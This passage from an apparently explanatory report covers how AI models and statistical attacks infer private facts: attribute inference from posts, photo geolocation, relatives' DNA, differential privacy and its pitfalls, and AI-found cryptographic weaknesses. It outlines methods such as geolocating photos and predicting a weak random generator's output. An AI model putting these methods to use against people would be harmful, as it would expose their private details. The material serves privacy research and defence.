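| Relationship status | 92% | 93% |
| Location | 86% | 90% |
| Age | 78% | 85% |
| Occupation | 72% | 98% |
| Education | 68% | 84% |
| Income | 63% | 79% |

Changing the method improved accuracy on occupation more than changing the model did. With the 2023 method, GPT-4 correctly inferred 74% of occupations from the synthetic comments and GPT-5 inferred 78%. With a four-agent method, GPT-4 inferred 95%.

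Some of the high figures are less impressive than they look. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) notes that gender is easier to infer than age range, city or occupation because there are fewer possible answers. Guessing gender by coin toss would be right about half the time. Staab and colleagues had no independent facts about the Reddit users, so they labelled the profiles by reading the comments. Their score therefore measures how often GPT-4 agreed with human readers, and can't show how often a model infers something people would miss.

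Du and colleagues could check inferences about academics and PhD students on Twitter more reliably, because these people's homepages list some of the same facts. After masking names, places and organisations in the tweets, they found that about 90% of GPT-5's inferences were right. This figure covers only the facts the program made an inference about, and they accept that it works less well on people who post little.

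An AI assistant that writes on someone's behalf can also reveal sensitive facts about them. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu et al., 2026) gave assistants the invented histories of people with conditions such as diabetes, then asked them to do chores such as booking a hotel. Another model read only the reply and made three guesses at what was sensitive. When told to protect privacy, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash stated the sensitive fact in fewer than 1% of cases. The guessing model still inferred it in 25%, 16% and 16% of cases respectively, after subtracting the rate for replies written without the sensitive history. A reply might request a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast, when asking only whether the room has a refrigerator would have met the need without the hint. A case counted as a leak if any of five replies revealed the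 fact, so a single reply would leak less often.

### Where someone was

A photograph can reveal where someone was even if a friend took and posted it. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Not Where You Think*, collected 525 outdoor photographs from around the world, leaving out famous landmarks and anything that directly stated the location. Their program has a model list the visual clues, then narrow the location from a broad region to a point. Using Google's Gemini 3 Flash, it placed 26% of the photographs within 1 km of where they were taken and 58% within 25 km, at a cost of about 17 cents per photograph.

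Broad features such as climate and terrain mostly helped the model find the region, while small, distinctive details let it find the street. Shi and colleagues therefore built a defence that edits those details to suggest a different place. It cut the share of pictures located to within 1 km from 26% to 4%. The person in the picture can't use this defence if someone else posts the original.

Specialised programs had seemed better than general models at working out where a photograph was taken, partly because of how researchers tested them. *Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined a large collection of street photographs and found that 98% of the test images came from photographers whose other pictures were in the training data. A program could therefore locate a picture by recognising its photographer's camera or habits. When the researchers kept each photographer's pictures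 out of either the training data or the test, one leading program's accuracy at naming the country fell from 73% to 47%, and two general models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol, rose to first and second place. Anyone can use such models without building a specialised program, so the older rankings understated the risk.

### What relatives' DNA reveals

Relatives share DNA, so their genetic data can describe someone who never took a test. Each child inherits a random half of a parent's DNA, and five children together carry about 97% of it. *Information Theory of Data Privacy* (Wu, Xia and He, 2017) gives the example of an old man whose hundred descendants join a genomic dataset. Their records reveal information about him because they are his family, whereas the study on smoking would have reached the same result without any one participant.

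A relative's test can also reveal a specific fact about someone who hasn't been tested. A single faulty gene causes Huntington's disease, and each child of someone with one faulty copy has a 50% chance of inheriting it. Suppose a woman's father had the disease and she has declined to be tested. Before she shows any symptoms, an adversary who knows only her family history can't do better than 50%, however capable it is, because the history doesn't show which copy she inherited. If her son then tests positive, she almost certainly carries the gene too.

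Relatives' DNA can also identify the person an anonymous sample came from. In 2018 Californian police identified the Golden State Killer, who had committed murders in the 1970s and 1980s, after a genealogy database matched crime-scene DNA to distant relatives. In *Identity inference of genomic data using long-range familial searches*, Erlich, Shor and colleagues (2018) estimated that about 60% of searches for someone of European descent in a database of 1.28 million people would find a third cousin or closer relative. An investigator can then trace that relative's ancestors and list their other descendants, which gives about 850 candidates. Knowing the target's sex, age to within five years and location to within 100 miles reduces the list to about 17.

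A small DNA database can include relatives of most people in a population because people have so many distant cousins. If someone has 200 third cousins, and each has a 2% chance of being in the database, the chance of at least one match is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. The fuller model by Erlich and colleagues likewise predicts that a database containing 2% of a population would provide a third-cousin match for nearly everyone in it. The testing company Ancestry has since collected DNA from more than 25 million people, though police usually search smaller databases. People from groups that rarely take such tests are less likely to have a match.

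### How predictable people are

Some facts remain hard to infer even from rich data. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams tried to predict how American children and their families would be doing when the child was 15. They had nearly 13,000 variables on 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, scored the predictions by

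R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is the true outcome, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average outcome in the training data. A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting the average for everyone scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes, which included eviction. At a score of 0.2, the typical error is only about 11% smaller than when predicting the average. A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the best entries.

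The teams made similar predictions with many different methods, which suggests that better methods alone would not have helped much. But they all learned from the same 2,100 or so families, too few to reveal every pattern among 13,000 variables. Their scores also set only a lower bound, 0.2, on what a perfect analyst could reach. For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families to look for missing information. They concluded that many life outcomes should be hard to predict even with complex algorithms and large datasets, partly because the data omit things that matter and some decisive events happen after the data are collected.

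In *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, Savcisens and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, on far more people, using Danish national records of health and work. It predicted which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years better than earlier methods did, but it scored only 0.41 on a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1.

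Both projects predicted the future, while an adversary often wants to know something that is already true. A child's grades at 15 depend partly on events that haven't happened by age nine, but an existing illness may affect what someone buys, eats and asks a hotel for. As with the census attack, a low average can also hide a few people who are much more exposed. Withholding a fact therefore protects it only if nothing the adversary can see correlates with it and nobody else's data reveal it. A more skilled adversary may find a correlation that nobody has noticed, and if the son of the woman who declined the Huntington's test takes one himself, his result could reveal hers.

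## What does differential privacy guarantee against an unlimited adversary?

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from one person's record, and in theory the limit holds however much the adversary knows or can compute. A data holder achieves this by adding a measured amount of randomness before publishing anything. An insurer can still learn from the published results that smoking is linked to lung disease and raise a smoker's premium.

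### Answering by coin flip

In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed randomised response, a way to ask embarrassing questions in surveys. In a common version, a researcher asks 10,000 nurses whether they have ever stolen medicine from work. Each nurse flips a coin in private. If it lands heads, she tells the truth. If it lands tails, she flips again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A nurse who has stolen medicine therefore says "yes" three times in four, and one who hasn't says "yes" one time in four.

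Suppose an adversary thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular nurse has stolen medicine. If she says "yes", the adversary should raise this to 75%, because thieves are three times as likely as other nurses to say "yes". A far more intelligent adversary would also stop at 75%, since her answer contains no other information about the theft and nobody recorded the coin flips. The researcher can still estimate how common theft is. If a share t of the nurses have stolen, about 1/4 + t/2 of the answers will be "yes", so 3,000 "yes" answers out of 10,000 imply that t is about 10%. The coin flips give this estimate a typical error of about 0.9 percentage points.

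### The definition

Differential privacy generalises this to any randomised computation. A computation M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every pair of databases D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and every set S of possible outputs. In some versions D′ lacks the person's record, and in others it contains a different record in its place. S could be "any figure above 40" or "the answer yes". The factor e^ε, where e is about 2.718, is the most that one person's data can multiply the probability of any output. D and D′ can trade places, so it is also the most that one person's data can divide it by. In the survey this factor is 3, which makes ε the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1.

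The number δ is a small allowance for outputs that break the limit, and in the survey it is zero. It must be tiny, as an example from Ganta and colleagues shows. A program picks one of n people at random and publishes that person's whole record. Any one person's data affects the output with probability only 1/n, so the program satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, even though it always exposes somebody. Data holders therefore choose a δ far below 1/n.

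### Adding noise to a count

For a published count, the standard method is the Laplace mechanism, which Hsu, Gaboardi and colleagues (2014), in *Differential Privacy*, illustrate with the share of smokers in a medical database. One person's data can change a count by at most 1. The data holder adds random noise v, drawn with probability density

(ε/2) · e^(−ε|v|)

Small noise is likely and large noise increasingly unlikely. If the true count is c, the density of publishing the figure r is (ε/2) · e^(−ε|r − c|). If one person's data were different, the count would be some c′ no more than 1 away. Dividing one density by the other gives

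e^(ε(|r − c′| − |r − c|)) ≤ e^(ε|c − c′|) ≤ e^ε

The first inequality holds because the distances from c and c′ to r differ by at most the distance between c and c′. Since the limit holds for every figure r, it also holds for every set of figures, so the definition is met with δ = 0.

Suppose a hospital publishes how many of its nurses take antidepressants, with ε = 1. The true number is 42, including Maria. The adversary knows about the other 41 and thinks there is a 50% chance that Maria takes them too. The hospital adds random noise of −2.3 and publishes 39.7. The probability density of that figure is 0.050 if the true count is 42 and 0.136 if it is 41, so the adversary lowers the probability for Maria to 27%, although she does take them. If the noise had been +1.8, the adversary would have raised it to 73%. No published figure could have moved the probability further in either direction.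 The noise is within 3 of zero 95% of the time, so the figure is still useful to the hospital's readers.

### Why cleverness doesn't help

An adversary can run any analysis on the published figure, but no analysis can weaken the guarantee. This is the post-processing property, and the proof is short. Let f be any analysis and T any set of conclusions. Let S be the set of published outputs that lead f to a conclusion in T. Then

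P[f(M(D)) ∈ T] = P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ = e^ε · P[f(M(D′)) ∈ T] + δ

So the conclusions satisfy the same limit as the output itself. If f is randomized, the argument applies to each possible outcome of its random choices, and therefore to their average. The proof doesn't depend on how long f takes or who invented it, so it covers methods that nobody has thought of yet.

The adversary may also have auxiliary information. Ganta and colleagues represent this as prior beliefs about the whole database, which the adversary updates by Bayes' rule. They compare what the adversary concludes from an output with what it would conclude from the same output if it knew that the data holder had replaced Maria's record with a default value. With δ = 0, the adversary's probabilities for any statement about the database differ between the two cases by at most e^ε − 1, whatever its prior beliefs.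 For ε = 0.1 this is about 10.5 percentage points. Above ε = 0.69 the bound exceeds 100 points and is useless, though other bounds still apply. Their version for δ above zero can fail with a probability proportional to n√δ, where n is the number of people in the database. For a million people, that bound is useful only if δ is well below 10⁻¹².

The guarantee compares what could happen when the hospital publishes something with Maria's data and without it. Hsu and colleagues express it in terms of harm. If Maria has a 1% chance of losing her job when she stays out of a study, taking part with ε = 0.1 can raise that chance to at most about 1.1%. Her risk could still be high for other reasons.

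### What ε means in odds

Bayes' rule turns ε into a limit on certainty. The adversary multiplies the odds that a person is in the database by the ratio of the two probabilities in the definition, and with δ = 0 this ratio is at most e^ε. As Kazan, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk*, show, an adversary who starts with probability p and knows everyone else's records can therefore end with at most

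p / (p + (1 − p) · e^(−ε))

The same definition limits any test for membership. If the adversary's test wrongly flags a share F of non-members, it correctly flags at most a share e^ε · F of members. Applying the definition to the people the test does not flag gives a second upper limit, 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − F), and the lower of the two applies.

| ε | Highest certainty from a 50% suspicion | Highest certainty from a 1% suspicion | Most members detected if 1% of non-members are wrongly flagged |
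|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 95% | 17% | 20% |
| 7 | 99.9% | 92% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.6% | 99.995% |

At ε = 1, even a perfect analyst who knows every other record learns only a little about the remaining one. At ε = 10, the guarantee places almost no limit on what the analyst could learn. Both are worst cases, and an actual release may reveal much less. But a data holder who relies on that is guessing about the adversary, which differential privacy was supposed to make unnecessary.

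Kazan and colleagues argue that ε limits how many percentage points the adversary's probability can rise, as well as the ratio by which it can rise. At ε = 1 the rise is at most 24 percentage points, and it is largest when the initial suspicion is 38%. They are replying to some critics who object that a limit on ratios misses what people care about, because a rise from 40% to 60% matters more than a rise from one in a million to two in a million.

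### Repeated releases and groups of people

Privacy losses add up, a property called composition. If a hospital publishes two figures with independent noise, one person's data can multiply the probability of each by up to e^ε, and so the probability of the pair by up to e^(2ε). For k figures, the total loss is at most kε. If the hospital published Maria's count 100 times with fresh noise and ε = 1 each time, the total ε would be 100, which is too large to give meaningful protection. The average of the published counts would typically be off by only 0.14, so anyone could round it to 42.

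Adding up many small privacy losses overstates the total, because some of the noisy figures will support the wrong conclusion. Kazan and colleagues quote a tighter formula, under which the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of releases. For 100 releases with ε = 0.1 each, simple addition gives ε = 10, while the tighter formula gives ε = 6.3 with δ at one in a million.

Unlike k-anonymity, differential privacy also composes across organisations. If two hospitals each published with ε = 0.5, the combined privacy loss for a patient of both would be at most 1, even if the hospitals had not coordinated. But nobody keeps a running total of each person's privacy loss, so the sum over all the organisations that hold someone's data could be very large.

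The guarantee applies to one person's data at a time and weakens for groups. Changing the data of k people is the same as making k one-person changes in a row, so the ratio can reach e^(kε). In the earlier example, ten relatives either all have a contagious disease or are all healthy. If an office publishes the number of cases with ε = 0.1, the household is protected only to the level of ε = 1, and an adversary who was 50% sure that Bob has the disease could become 73% sure. The same arithmetic applies when one person contributes several records and the data holder protects each record separately.

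### Large values of ε

*Algorithms with More Granular Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Ghazi, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) reports that theory suggests ε should be at most 1, but values of 10 or more are common in practice. If a data holder adds Laplace noise to a count at ε = 10, rounding the result gives the exact count more than 99% of the time.

The 2020 US census used an even larger value. For the figures used to draw electoral districts, the Census Bureau set ε at 17.14 for data about people and 2.47 for data about housing. Since e^17.14 is about 28 million, an adversary could in the worst case turn a one-in-a-million suspicion into 96.5% certainty. A typical adversary would achieve far less, because the Bureau divides the total ε among a huge number of counts, from the nation down to single blocks, and each count receives much more noise than the total suggests. The noise made the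 Bureau's own re-identification attack, described earlier, far less precise, but that was only one attack. The theorem rules out very little at this ε, so the privacy of the census data depends partly on nobody finding a much better attack.

The Bureau also published some figures without noise, including the total population of each state. *Randomness Concerns When Deploying Differential Privacy* (Garfinkel and Leclerc, 2020) acknowledges that these exact totals weaken the guarantee. An adversary who somehow knew everyone else the census had counted in a state could subtract their number from the state's total to find out whether the census had counted one particular person.

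The privacy loss that companies allow, measured by ε, varies widely. In 2017 Jun Tang and colleagues found that Apple's software allowed an ε of up to 16 every day for four features. Google later trained a Spanish next-word predictor for its phone keyboard with an ε of about 9 per user. *Differential Privacy Configurations Comparative Analysis* (2025) reports that values of ε span a wider range in industry than in academic research, and that companies disclose too little about their settings. Desfontaines's *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy* has a separate section for projects that claim to use the method but don't publish their parameters. Such a claim means very little without ε and the unit it applies to, because almost any amount of noise satisfies the definition for some ε.

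Desfontaines points out in *What's up with all these large privacy budgets?* that ε = 7 could turn a 10% suspicion into more than 99% certainty. One possible defence of such values, which Ghazi and colleagues examine, is that ε covers a person's whole record. If a record has 20 attributes and the loss for each is 0.5, the total is 10, but an adversary seeking just one attribute can raise its confidence from 50% to at most 62%. This protection is weaker if the attributes are related, because the adversary can then use all of them to infer the one it wants.

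### Who adds the noise, and to what

Most of these calculations assume a trusted curator, an organisation that collects everyone's true data and adds noise only to what it publishes. The guarantee does not cover an adversary who breaks into the curator's computers. Garfinkel and Leclerc therefore exclude this attack from their analysis of the census.

In the local model, people add noise to their own data before sending it, as in the coin-flip survey, so there is no central store of true answers to steal. But the results are much less accurate than those from a trusted curator. With 10,000 nurses, randomised response estimates the number of thieves with a typical error of 87, compared with 1.3 for a curator using Laplace noise with the same ε. The gap widens with more people, because the local model's error grows with the square root of their number while the curator's stays constant. Companies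 that use the local model often compensate with a larger ε, which weakens the protection against anyone who sees the individual reports.

The protected unit can also be smaller than a person. Kazan and colleagues list deployments that protect a user's data for one day, a single action, or whether someone made a trip in a given week. Suppose an app publishes usage statistics with ε = 1 per user per day. This protects what someone did on a single day. For a daily habit, the limit on privacy loss after a year is ε = 365, and the noise may no longer hide the habit. A guarantee for each visit could mislead a nurse who visits the same clinic every week, because she needs protection for the whole pattern of visits.

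### Noise that a computer can't produce

The proof for the Laplace mechanism uses real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. Computers store only a limited number of digits, and in 2012 the computer scientist Ilya Mironov showed that this can break the guarantee. A program that adds rounded noise to 41 can produce only certain results, and the set is slightly different for 42. Suppose the hospital's program publishes a figure whose last digits could arise from 42 but not from 41. An adversary who knows how the program works can be certain about Maria, however small ε was meant to be. Readers looking at the first few digits would notice nothing wrong. Programmers can avoid the problem by adding whole-number noise to counts.

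Randomness is a harder problem, because a program without a physical source of it has to use a pseudorandom generator, which starts from a short random seed. Garfinkel and Leclerc estimated that the 2020 census needed about 90 terabytes of random data. The Census Bureau's prototype used the Mersenne Twister, Python's default generator, whose future output anyone can predict after seeing 624 numbers. Most of the Bureau's detailed counts for small areas are truly zero, so their noisy versions contain only noise. An adversary who knew of 313 such zeros in a row, and could work backwards from the noise to the generator's numbers, could have predicted the rest of the noise and subtracted it from every other count. Garfinkel and Leclerc say the attack would have needed more work to be practical, but they considered the generator unfit for protecting confidential data.

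The Bureau planned to replace it with a generator based on AES, a standard encryption method, with a seed drawn partly from hardware. An adversary with unlimited computing power could try every possible seed and subtract the noise each one would have produced. Nearly every wrong seed would leave impossible results, such as negative numbers of people, while the right one would leave the true counts. The Bureau has since released noisy counts of this kind, which the adversary could use to check each seed.

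Garfinkel and Leclerc assumed an attacker with "unbounded mathematical skills and computational capabilities" who could not crack AES-256. Strictly, these assumptions conflict, because an attacker with unlimited computing power could try all 2²⁵⁶ keys. Garfinkel and Leclerc could therefore prove only computational differential privacy, which Mironov and colleagues had defined for adversaries with limited computing power. The difference would matter if someone discovered a weakness in AES, but not if the adversary could only guess seeds, since nobody could try even a tiny fraction of them.

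True physical randomness would restore the original guarantee, but the data holder would have to trust the device that supplies it. Outside reviewers were uneasy about relying only on a generator inside an Intel chip, which they couldn't inspect. A Census official suggested generating randomness from video of lava lamps, as the internet company Cloudflare does, but fire-safety rules prohibit the lamps at the Bureau's headquarters.

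### Private language models

Developers can train a language model with differential privacy so that it can't depend much on any one piece of training text. In ordinary training, a program calculates for each example how the model's parameters should change to predict that example better, then applies the average change. In private training, the program first shrinks any change above a fixed size, which limits each example's influence. It then adds random noise to the sum before updating the model. Each update has a small privacy loss, and composition gives the total for the whole training run. The guarantee covers everything anyone later does with the finished model, by the post-processing property, including extraction attacks that don't exist yet.

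*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a Google model with 1 billion parameters, trained with differential privacy from the start on the same mixture of data as the company's Gemma 2 models. Its developers report an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about 10⁻¹⁰. At ε = 2, an adversary who is 50% sure that a text was in the training data can become at most 88% sure. The model was much less accurate as a result of this training, and Google said its performance was close to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

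This guarantee protects each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not each person. A nurse's only comment about her hospital would probably fit in one sequence, and the model could learn almost nothing specific from it. If her comments appeared in 20 sequences, their combined limit would be ε = 40, which gives her practically no protection in the worst case. The same is true of a phone number that many websites have copied.

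Training takes less computation if developers start from an ordinary model and use differential privacy only for fine-tuning, the later training on a smaller set of data. VaultGemma's developers warn that this creates "a false sense of security", because the model may already have memorised personal details from its original training data. A hospital could fine-tune such a model on its patients' notes and truthfully say that the notes have a strong privacy guarantee, while the model still outputs someone's address from the web.

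*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) concerns another drawback, models' tendency to state invented facts. Some drawback of this kind is hard to avoid because the definition of differential privacy doesn't distinguish secrets from useful facts. If only one sequence in the training data mentions the year a village school opened, a private model can barely learn that year, for the same reason it can barely learn a patient's diagnosis. A developer could remove the noise for texts that are safe to memorise, but would first have to identify them.

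### Noise and small groups

The noise that protects people also makes statistics about small groups less accurate. At ε = 1, Laplace noise exceeds 3 one time in 20. An error of 3 is 7% of a count of 42, but less than 0.01% of a count of 42,000. The Census Bureau also adjusted its noisy counts so that none was negative. Where a group had no members in an area, this removed errors below zero but kept those above, so the count was too high on average. Since the counts also had to add up to the totals for larger areas, the counts for bigger groups had to be slightly too low.

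Many demographers and social scientists objected to working with less accurate data, and the US government acted on such complaints. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order that took effect on 4 June, bans the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from using "noise infusion" in any statistical product. They must instead coarsen their figures, for example by rounding or by combining small areas, and may withhold figures only as a last resort. The Census Bureau's leaders interpret the order as also banning the household swapping it used before 2020.

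The order's supporters have a reasonable point about small groups. An unnamed official quoted in Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* said that small populations are the hardest to protect and also "the ones who get hurt the most by disclosure avoidance". Officials also argued that noise changes published figures in ways that are hard to explain to the people who use them.

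The alternatives are likely to hurt the same groups more. In *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, Desfontaines says that the Bureau chose differential privacy because it kept the statistics more useful than any other method that stopped the reconstruction attack. A noisy count of 42 people in a rural town still gives readers an estimate, but they get none for the town if the Bureau combines it with its neighbours or withholds the figure. In *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?*, Jarosz, Lee and Dick (2026) report that the Bureau has indefinitely delayed its 2025 American Community Survey data, and they expect less detail from the 2030 census too. The last redistricting data without noise, from 1980, had less information on race, no voting-age population, and block-level figures for only some areas.

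Any method faces the same conflict, because accurate statistics about three people nearly amount to their records. Differential privacy lets an office choose how much accuracy to give up and state the protection it gets in return as a number. Coarsening has no comparable number, and the protection it gives depends on which other tables exist. Coarsening also leaves every published figure either exact or wrong by a known amount. Desfontaines argues that this helps attackers, who no longer have to work out which errors are likely before solving for the records. Under the new order, the Bureau must judge the risk of each product separately, and its leaders acknowledge that advances in AI are making that harder.

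## Will encryption hold against machine cryptanalysts?

Encryption turns a message into text that looks random to anyone without the right key. Like the pseudorandom generators described earlier, most schemes offer only computational security. An adversary with unlimited computing power could find the key, but a real one would need far too long. The best-known exception is the one-time pad, which uses up a random key as long as the message.

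### What nobody has proved

Public-key encryption lets strangers communicate privately without first sharing a secret. For many public-key schemes, cryptographers prove that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve a certain mathematical problem. They assume that nobody can solve this problem efficiently, because many people have tried and failed. The proof may be flawless, but the assumption, like the earlier premise about hash functions, is based only on what people have discovered.

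A proof that such a problem is hard would also settle whether P equals NP, a major open question in mathematics. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. Finding a key belongs to NP because a computer can quickly check a guess by trying it. If P = NP, an efficient method for finding keys must exist, though one that took n¹⁰⁰ steps for an n-bit key would be too slow to threaten encryption in practice. A proof that P ≠ NP wouldn't guarantee that encryption is safe, because it would show only that some cases of a problem are hard, while encryption needs nearly every randomly chosen key to be hard to find.

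In October 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP. The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve a standard type of logic puzzle must grow exponentially with the number of variables. The result doesn't establish that P equals NP (Popular AI, 2026, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*). Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the new algorithm is still an exhaustive search for every puzzle with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer could store a puzzle that large. An AI can therefore disprove a basic assumption about which problems are hard to compute without making any encryption key in actual use easier to find.

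### Brute force and insight

An adversary can always try every key, which is called brute force. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and each added bit doubles that number. A machine that tested a billion billion keys per second would need about 11 trillion years to try every 128-bit key, and half that on average to find the right one. A million such machines would still need about five million years on average.

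A better analyst contributes ideas that make most of this work unnecessary. Suppose the secret is a whole number x between 0 and 9,999. The adversary knows a number g and the result h of multiplying x copies of g together, keeping only the remainder after division by a large prime. Finding x from g and h is called the discrete logarithm problem, and brute force could take 10,000 attempts. The mathematician Daniel Shanks split the secret into two parts, x = 100i + j, where i and j are both between 0 and 99. Since gˣ = h, it follows that

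g^(100i) = h · g^(−j)

The adversary calculates the left side for all 100 values of i and the right side for all 100 values of j, then looks for a number that appears in both lists. This takes about 200 calculations instead of 10,000. For a 256-bit secret, the same method reduces the work from 2²⁵⁶ steps to about 2¹²⁸, so cryptographers have rated 256-bit elliptic curves at only 128 bits of security.

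### What the main schemes rely on

| Scheme | What the adversary has to do | Structure it could exploit | Best-known quantum attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric ciphers, such as AES | find the key that both sides share | little, because designers mix the data in many rounds | Grover's algorithm, about 2⁶⁴ steps for a 128-bit key |
| RSA | find the two primes that multiply to a known number | a lot; 3,072-bit keys are needed for about 128 bits of security | Shor's algorithm, which is efficient |
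| Elliptic curves | reverse a long chain of additions of points on a curve | less than RSA, judging by published attacks | Shor's algorithm, which is efficient |
| Lattice schemes, such as ML-KEM | solve equations that contain small errors | some, in the versions designed for speed | none that is practical |

Most private communication combines a public-key method with a symmetric cipher such as AES. When a nurse opens her hospital's website, her browser and the site use the public-key method to agree on a fresh key, then use AES with that key to encrypt everything else. An adversary who breaks the public-key step gets the AES key and can read the messages without breaking AES.

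Nobody has built a quantum computer large enough to run these attacks on real keys. If someone does, longer RSA keys will help little, because doubling the key length makes Shor's algorithm only about eight times as much work. Symmetric ciphers would survive much better. Grover's algorithm must run its steps in sequence, so a million quantum computers would finish only a thousand times faster than one. A 256-bit key also raises the work to about 2¹²⁸ steps.

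The US standards agency NIST has therefore chosen new public-key methods for governments and companies to adopt, called post-quantum cryptography. Its main standards are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures, which prove who sent something. Both are based on lattices. In a toy version, the secret is two numbers, 2 and 7, and all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 17. The owner publishes equations such as these:

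3a + 5b ≈ 8

11a + 4b ≈ 15

The exact answers are 7 and 16, but the owner has changed each by 1. Anyone could find a and b from the exact answers by school algebra, but each step of that algebra combines the errors and makes them larger. Trying all 289 pairs would solve the toy version, but the smallest version of ML-KEM has 512 unknowns, each with up to 3,329 possible values in the public arithmetic. Solving it is equivalent to finding which point of a regular grid, or lattice, with hundreds of dimensions is nearest to a given position.

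A fully random set of coefficients for 512 equations would contain 262,144 numbers. ML-KEM runs faster because it uses a repeating pattern in which 1,024 numbers determine all the others. A lattice with this kind of pattern is called a structured lattice, and the pattern gives an analyst something to exploit that a generic lattice doesn't have.

### What AI models broke in 2026

In July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that NIST is considering as a future standard. According to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026), the model discovered a previously unknown symmetry in HAWK's lattice. The attack recovered a secret key for HAWK-256, a version meant as a challenge for attackers, in about three hours and 42 minutes on one 96-core server. No real system used that version, and the attack didn't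 extend to other lattice schemes, but the result shows that a model can find an idea that makes brute force unnecessary.

The same model made an existing attack on a weakened form of AES with a 128-bit key 200 to 800 times faster by removing a step that required guessing. The weakened form has seven rounds of mixing instead of the full ten. The attack works from both ends towards the middle, much like Shanks's method. Even an 800-fold speedup reduces security by less than 10 bits, and the attack still requires the target to encrypt an impractical number of messages chosen by the adversary. In August, researchers reported automated breaks of eight published constructions. Many published schemes have had far less scrutiny than AES, so they are usually much easier to break.

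On 30 November, Anthropic released four papers on lattices, based on work by an internal version of Claude. One describes a quantum attack on structured lattices. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 cryptographers, published a review the same day, and some of its members had been studying the results for two weeks. The group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) puts the attack at far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, even against the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Older attacks need far fewer operations but are also far from practical.

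The new attack matters because of how its cost grows. If the pattern in the lattice has size n, the cost grows roughly like n^(log n), while the cost of older attacks grows exponentially. Suppose an old attack takes 2^(n/2) steps and a new one takes 2^(20(log₂ n)²). The figures are invented, but the new attack's cost grows at about the rate that CIRG describes:

| Size of the pattern (n) | Old attack | New attack |
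|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2¹²⁸ steps | 2¹²⁸⁰ steps |
| 65,536 | 2³²⁷⁶⁸ steps | 2⁵¹²⁰ steps |

The new attack is far better at the larger size but useless at the smaller one. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and gain security by adding blocks of that size. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, therefore advised organisations already using these standards to do nothing for now.

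Researchers draw different conclusions about the longer term. Anthropic said it was "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics behind the two standards over the long run (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). CIRG expects others to improve the attack soon, but says it is unclear whether the improvements will make the standards easier to break. An 800-fold speedup, like the one for the AES attack, would remove only 10 of more than 1,000 bits, so a practical attack would need at least one more major idea. Anthropic found no better attack on lattice schemes using ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on generic lattices.

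### The weaknesses that nobody has published

Two days after the lattice papers came out, the US signals-intelligence agency NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's cyber office said jointly that AI companies had reported other discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The three bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. On the same day, the NSA told operators of classified and military systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography.

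Anthropic (2026) gave a few more details in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December. Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed, and a software fix won't remove them.

| | Lattice papers | Undisclosed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Who found them | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
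| What they affect | structured lattices, including those behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA | some cryptography that protects the internet, but not NIST's post-quantum standards |
| Whether the attack needs a quantum computer | yes | not stated |
| Cost of an attack | far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations | not stated, but "not an immediate threat" in substance |
| Published method | yes | no |

The companies say the two sets of findings are unrelated. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing the research Anthropic had reported. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, notes that this statement seems to refer only to the lattice papers. The assurance that the undisclosed weaknesses don't affect those standards comes from the companies.

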